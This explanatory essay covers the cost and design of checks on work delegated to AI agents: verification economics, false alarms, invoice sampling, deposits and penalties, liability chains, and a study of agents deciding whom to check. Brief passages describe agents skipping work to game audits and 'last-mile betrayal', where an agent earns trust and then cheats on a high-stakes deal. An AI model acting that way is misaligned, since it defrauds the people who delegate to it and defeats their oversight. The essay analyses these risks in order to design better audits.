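Holding back the commit until 17:00 gives a bookkeeper time to compare invoices with delivery records, but the bookkeeper's time costs money. A check pays for itself if

cost of the check < chance of an error × chance of catching it × loss avoided.

Suppose 2% of an agent's results are wrong, a check catches 90% of the errors, and each uncaught error costs $5,000. Checking a result is then worth up to 0.02 × 0.9 × $5,000 = $90. For the furniture maker, suppose 1% of the invoice amounts are wrong, and a bookkeeper can check an invoice for €6 and also catches 90% of errors. Checking an invoice is then worthwhile only if an error on it would cost more than €6 / (0.01 × 0.9) ≈ €667.

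Checks also reduce what the company saves by delegating. If a bookkeeper could reconcile an invoice from scratch for €8 and the accounting firm charges €3, adding a €6 check brings the cost of delegating to €9, which is more than the bookkeeper would cost. Tomašev and colleagues suggest doing short, low-stakes tasks directly, because the cost of negotiating, writing contracts and checking could exceed the value of the task.

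When several checks are available, the company should compare the extra cost of a stronger one with the extra loss it avoids. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) derives this rule for agents working in sequence. In the $5,000 example, suppose one check catches 90% of errors for $20 and another catches 95% for $30. The stronger check costs $10 more but avoids only $5 more in losses.

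In Anand and Singh's model, even a mediocre check prevents most wrong results in a long chain. If each agent introduces a new error 2% of the time and nobody checks, eventually almost every result is wrong. If each agent catches half of the errors it receives, the share of wrong results settles at 3.9%, and if it catches 90%, at 2.2%. They tested these formulas only in simulations.

A second check is worth less than the first because fewer errors remain. After a check that catches 90% of errors, only 0.2% of results are still wrong, so another equally good and independent check is worth $9 instead of $90. It is worth even less if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. In the model in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), auditors built on the same underlying system tend to miss the same errors.

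Varying the level of checking from case to case can also help. *BudgetVerify* (2026) trained software to choose one of three levels of checking for each financial question. This approach cost less than always using the strongest checker and came close to its accuracy, sometimes matching or exceeding it. One possible reason is that the strongest checker changed some answers that were already right.

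### The cost of rejecting good work

A check that rejects good results creates extra work, which the basic rule leaves out. If p is the chance of an error, d the chance of catching it, L the loss avoided, f the share of good results the check rejects, and R the cost of sorting out each wrongful rejection, then

value of the check = p × d × L − (1 − p) × f × R.

Suppose the check in the $5,000 example rejects 5% of good results, and each of these costs $40 to sort out. The check's value falls only from $90 to about $88 per result. But if an error costs $100 instead of $5,000, the check avoids $1.80 of loss per result and causes $1.96 of extra work, so the company would be better off without the check even if it were free.

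Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, measured this problem in software that looks for false citations in scientific papers. They consider a 2% share of false citations realistic. At that rate, their results imply the following for 1,000 citations:

| Checker | False citations found, out of 20 | Real citations flagged, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 | 151 |
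| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18 | 688 |

A person has to look at every flag. Opus 4.7 finds one more false citation than Gemini 2.5 Pro for about every 13 extra flags, which may be worthwhile if a false citation would do serious damage. DeepSeek-V3.2 finds no more false citations than Opus 4.7 but produces more than four times as many false alarms. These models are no longer the newest, and rewording the prompt changed a model's false alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points.

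### Sampling the 1,000 invoices

The furniture maker could check a random sample instead of the whole batch. If ten of the 1,000 invoices are wrong, the chance that a sample of 100 misses all ten is

(900/1,000) × (899/999) × … × (891/991) = 35%.

| Invoices checked | Chance of missing all ten errors | Chance of missing one particular error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 95% |
| 100 | 35% | 90% |
| 258 | 5% | 74% |
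| 500 | 0.1% | 50% |

On average, a sample of 100 invoices contains only one of the ten wrong ones, so checking it removes few of the errors in the batch. The sample is more useful for deciding whether to check the rest. If the bookkeeper finds three errors in it, the company has good reason to hold the batch back.

Random sampling is poor at catching rare, severe errors. If nine of the wrong invoices are off by €10 and one by €20,000, a sample of 100 misses the expensive one 90% of the time. Targeted checks can do much better. If the ledger blocks any amount above the invoice total, a €20,000 overpayment can occur only on an invoice for more than €20,000. The bookkeeper could check all of those invoices, since there may be only a few. A program could also compare every supplier's bank details with those on earlier payments.

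The company should still sample the smaller invoices at random. If it never checked any below €5,000, a dishonest operator could skip the work on all of them. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) makes its audits random for this reason, arguing that predictable audits are no better than none against an agent that games the system.

### Deposits, penalties and disputes

Checks can also discourage bad work if the delegatee stands to lose money. Tomašev and colleagues propose contracts that work like this:

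1. Before starting, the delegatee puts down a deposit. A program holds it, along with the delegator's payment.
2. When the delegatee delivers the work, the contract treats it as successful unless the delegator challenges it within a set period.
3. To make a challenge, the delegator has to put down a matching deposit.
4. If no program can settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides.
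5. Depending on the ruling, the program returns the deposit or takes it as a penalty.

The matching deposit discourages unfounded complaints, but it could also discourage small, justified ones. Suppose each side puts down $500 and the loser forfeits it. A delegator who could recover $100 should challenge only if the chance of winning is above 500/600, or 83%. Justified complaints can also come too late. If the dispute period lasts a week and the furniture maker discovers the hinge overpayment at the end of the month, the firm keeps its deposit, though the error can still lower the accounting agent's reputation.

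To remove the incentive to skip work, the expected penalty has to be at least as large as the gain:

share of tasks audited × chance of detection × penalty ≥ gain from skipping.

If an agent gains $10 by skipping a task, the penalty is $500, and an audit detects skipped work 90% of the time, the delegator has to audit about 10 / (0.9 × 500) = 2.2% of tasks to remove the incentive to skip.

| Penalty | Share of tasks to audit |
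|---|---|
| $10 | Impossible (over 100%) |
| $50 | 22% |
| $500 | 2.2% |
| $5,000 | 0.2% |

For 1,000 invoices, 2.2% means 23 audits. A random sample that small would miss all ten wrong invoices 79% of the time, so an audit rate that deters skipping can still be far too low to find mistakes.

False accusations weaken the deterrent because honest operators pay penalties too. If an audit wrongly penalizes 5% of honest work, honesty lowers an operator's chance of being penalized in an audit by only 85 percentage points, and the required audit rate rises to 2.4%. Honest operators would also have to charge more to cover undeserved penalties.

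The threat of an audit must also remain credible. Once audits have deterred everyone from skipping work, there is none left to find, and the company may be tempted to stop paying for audits. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) studies audits in which the delegator commits to the probabilities in advance, with either a fixed budget or a cost for each audit.

### What penalties can't fix

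Penalties deter only those who respond to them. Reid and colleagues point out that human employees are restrained by threats such as dismissal and liability, which don't apply to AI agents. The accounting firm can respond to a penalty, for example by choosing a better model or telling its agent to open every invoice. But an operator who plans to disappear has little to lose beyond the deposit. Reid and colleagues describe "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds up trust over many small deals and then cheats when the stakes are highest. If cheating on the final deal gains $5,000, a $500 deposit won't prevent it, even if the delegator audits every task.

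A penalty also doesn't make an agent more competent. An agent that misreads 1,020 as 1,200 doesn't know it has made a mistake, so the threat of a penalty won't lead it to correct the number. A large deposit may deter operators who know their agents are poor, but an operator who overestimates an agent will pay the deposit and take the job. The furniture maker may then recover money after an error, but it still needs evidence of the agent's competence and checks on its work to prevent errors.

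### Who bears the loss in a chain

In the framework Tomašev and colleagues propose, liability follows the contracts. Suppose the accounting agent again hands the delivery notes to another company's reading agent, which misreads the hinge delivery. The furniture maker claims its €1,530 from the accounting firm, which can't avoid liability by blaming its subcontractor. The accounting firm then makes its own claim against the reading agent's owner.

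How the loss is finally divided depends on what each party agreed to and can pay. If the reading agent's owner has limited its liability to €200, the accounting firm bears the other €1,330. If the accounting firm is bankrupt and only its €500 deposit remains, the furniture maker loses €1,030. It has no contract with the reading agent's owner, so it bears this loss even if that owner could easily pay.

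Contracts also work badly when nobody clearly caused the loss. Reid and colleagues note that each organization may hold only its own part of the record, and that some harms come from several reasonable actions, none of them decisive. The twelve erased payments are close to this, since both agents did their tasks correctly. Reid and colleagues suggest assigning accountability in advance to people such as system owners, so it doesn't depend on finding a single culprit afterwards. The furniture maker could make whoever runs the ledger responsible for lost updates, since that person can prevent them.

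How the loss is divided also affects how much checking people do. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can check an AI system's output and redo the task after finding an error. For the worker,

value of checking = (1 − pₐ) × [(b + ℓ) × p_w − C_w] × φ − C_v.

Here pₐ is the chance that the AI system is right, b the worker's benefit from success, ℓ the worker's loss from failure, and p_w the chance that the worker gets the task right when redoing it. C_w is the cost of redoing the task, φ the chance of catching an error, and C_v the cost of checking.

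In the earlier example, a check is worth $90 to a company. If the employee who does the check would bear only $500 of the $5,000 loss, it is worth $9 to the employee, leaving aside the cost of redoing the work. If the check takes $20 worth of effort, the employee will sensibly skip it, though the company would want it done.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi prove that a tiny difference in a worker's ability to find errors can completely change how the worker uses AI. For example, suppose checking takes effort worth $8.50. A worker who would catch 90% of errors gains $9 from checking, so she checks. A worker who would catch 80% gains only $8, so she skips the check and catches none. The result is theoretical and concerns human workers, but an accounting firm deciding whether to check its reading agent's work faces the same calculation.

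### How agents decide whom to check

Agents may also decide for themselves how much to check one another. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, a study from June, tested this with a game in which four agents try to escape from a room. Each agent has one arithmetic puzzle, and the password combines all four answers. An agent can see who has endorsed an answer to another puzzle, but not the answer itself. In each round, it can do one of three things:

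- pass;
- pay one of its four coins to see another agent's puzzle and solve it;
- submit a password.

If an agent submits the right password, all surviving agents escape. An agent that submits a wrong password dies, and if no agent submits a password, a random agent dies. Each agent that escapes scores the number of coins it has left.

Three of the agents, A, B and C, used the model under test. The fourth, D, was a script that gave right or wrong answers on a fixed schedule. Chen compared agents that could remember earlier games to agents that used the same model but couldn't. The table gives the average number of checks per game in games where D was right.

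| Model | No memory of earlier games | D always right | D wrong only in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

Four models checked much less when D had a good record. The drop for GPT-5.4-mini was small, and the paper is inconsistent about whether it is statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept checking almost as much as agents without a memory.

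Most models, though not Sonnet 4.6, checked more after D failed early than when D was always right. GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at D, up from 7% without a memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 3% to 28%. The two Claude models still aimed only about a quarter of their checks at D and the rest at teammates that had never been scripted to fail. When D failed twice after three good games, Opus 4.6 made 2.5 checks per game, almost double its rate with a reliable D.

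How much the agents checked D only roughly matched how reliable D was. Chen compared two schedules in which D failed twice in eleven games. When D failed in the first two games, Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at D. When D failed in games 1 and 5, that share was only 24%, even though the second failure was more recent. Opus 4.6 showed a smaller difference, 53% against 37%. The total number of checks was nearly the same under both schedules, so the timing changed how the models distributed their checks. The agents also had to infer D's mistakes from conflicting endorsements or a failed password, so some may have missed a failure.

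GPT-5.1 had the highest score under every schedule and Gemini 2.5 Flash the lowest. Of the Flash agents that died, 99% died because nobody had submitted a password. But the game strongly favors quick decisions. A wrong password costs the agent that submits it at most four coins, so for its own score, paying one coin to check D makes sense only if D's chance of error is above 25%. Even the version of D that failed in two of eleven games was below that threshold, at 18%. The furniture maker can usually pay a supplier a day late at little cost, so it can check more.

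The puzzles used one- and two-digit arithmetic, so an agent that paid to see one could easily find the right answer. Checking a delivery note is less reliable and can take as long as the original job. The samples were small, with five runs per model for the reliable D and ten for each failure schedule. Because D followed a script, the study can't show how agents would respond to a partner that earns their trust to cheat them later. Until that is tested, a company would do better to set audit rates itself than to let its agents choose them.

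### Whether poorer users get less protection

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that markets offer cheap delegation for routine tasks and more thoroughly checked delegation for critical ones. They warn that safety could then become "a luxury good", because people with little money may have to accept unchecked work. Competition could make this worse, since an agent that skips expensive checks can charge less and work faster. They therefore want a minimum level of reliability for everyone, and mandatory checks for tasks such as financial transactions and handling health data.

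The cost rule supports an objection to such mandates. If an agent makes a $20 purchase with a 2% chance of error, a check that catches 90% of errors saves an average of 36 cents. Requiring a $5 check would raise the price for everyone, and the poorest users might lose the service. Chen also opposes requiring agents to check one another as much as possible, because delay can do harm too.

But this answer follows from the rule only if the purchase price is the whole loss. A $200 error may be a nuisance to one person and leave another unable to pay the rent. The missed rent should count as part of the loss, but a provider that doesn't bear it has no reason to include it. Making the provider liable would help, although someone with little money may be unable to pursue a claim or put down a matching deposit.

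Mandatory checks are easiest to defend when a program can do them at almost no cost, such as multiplying price by quantity. They are harder to justify for small tasks that need a human reviewer. Tomašev and colleagues present unequal protection as a risk but don't measure how common it is.

A minimum standard for checking would not remove another inequality, the difference in how well agents negotiate. Reid and colleagues cite experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which more capable agents got better terms when negotiating with weaker ones. If a poorer user has a weaker agent, it could follow its instructions, pass every check and still pay more for the same hinges.
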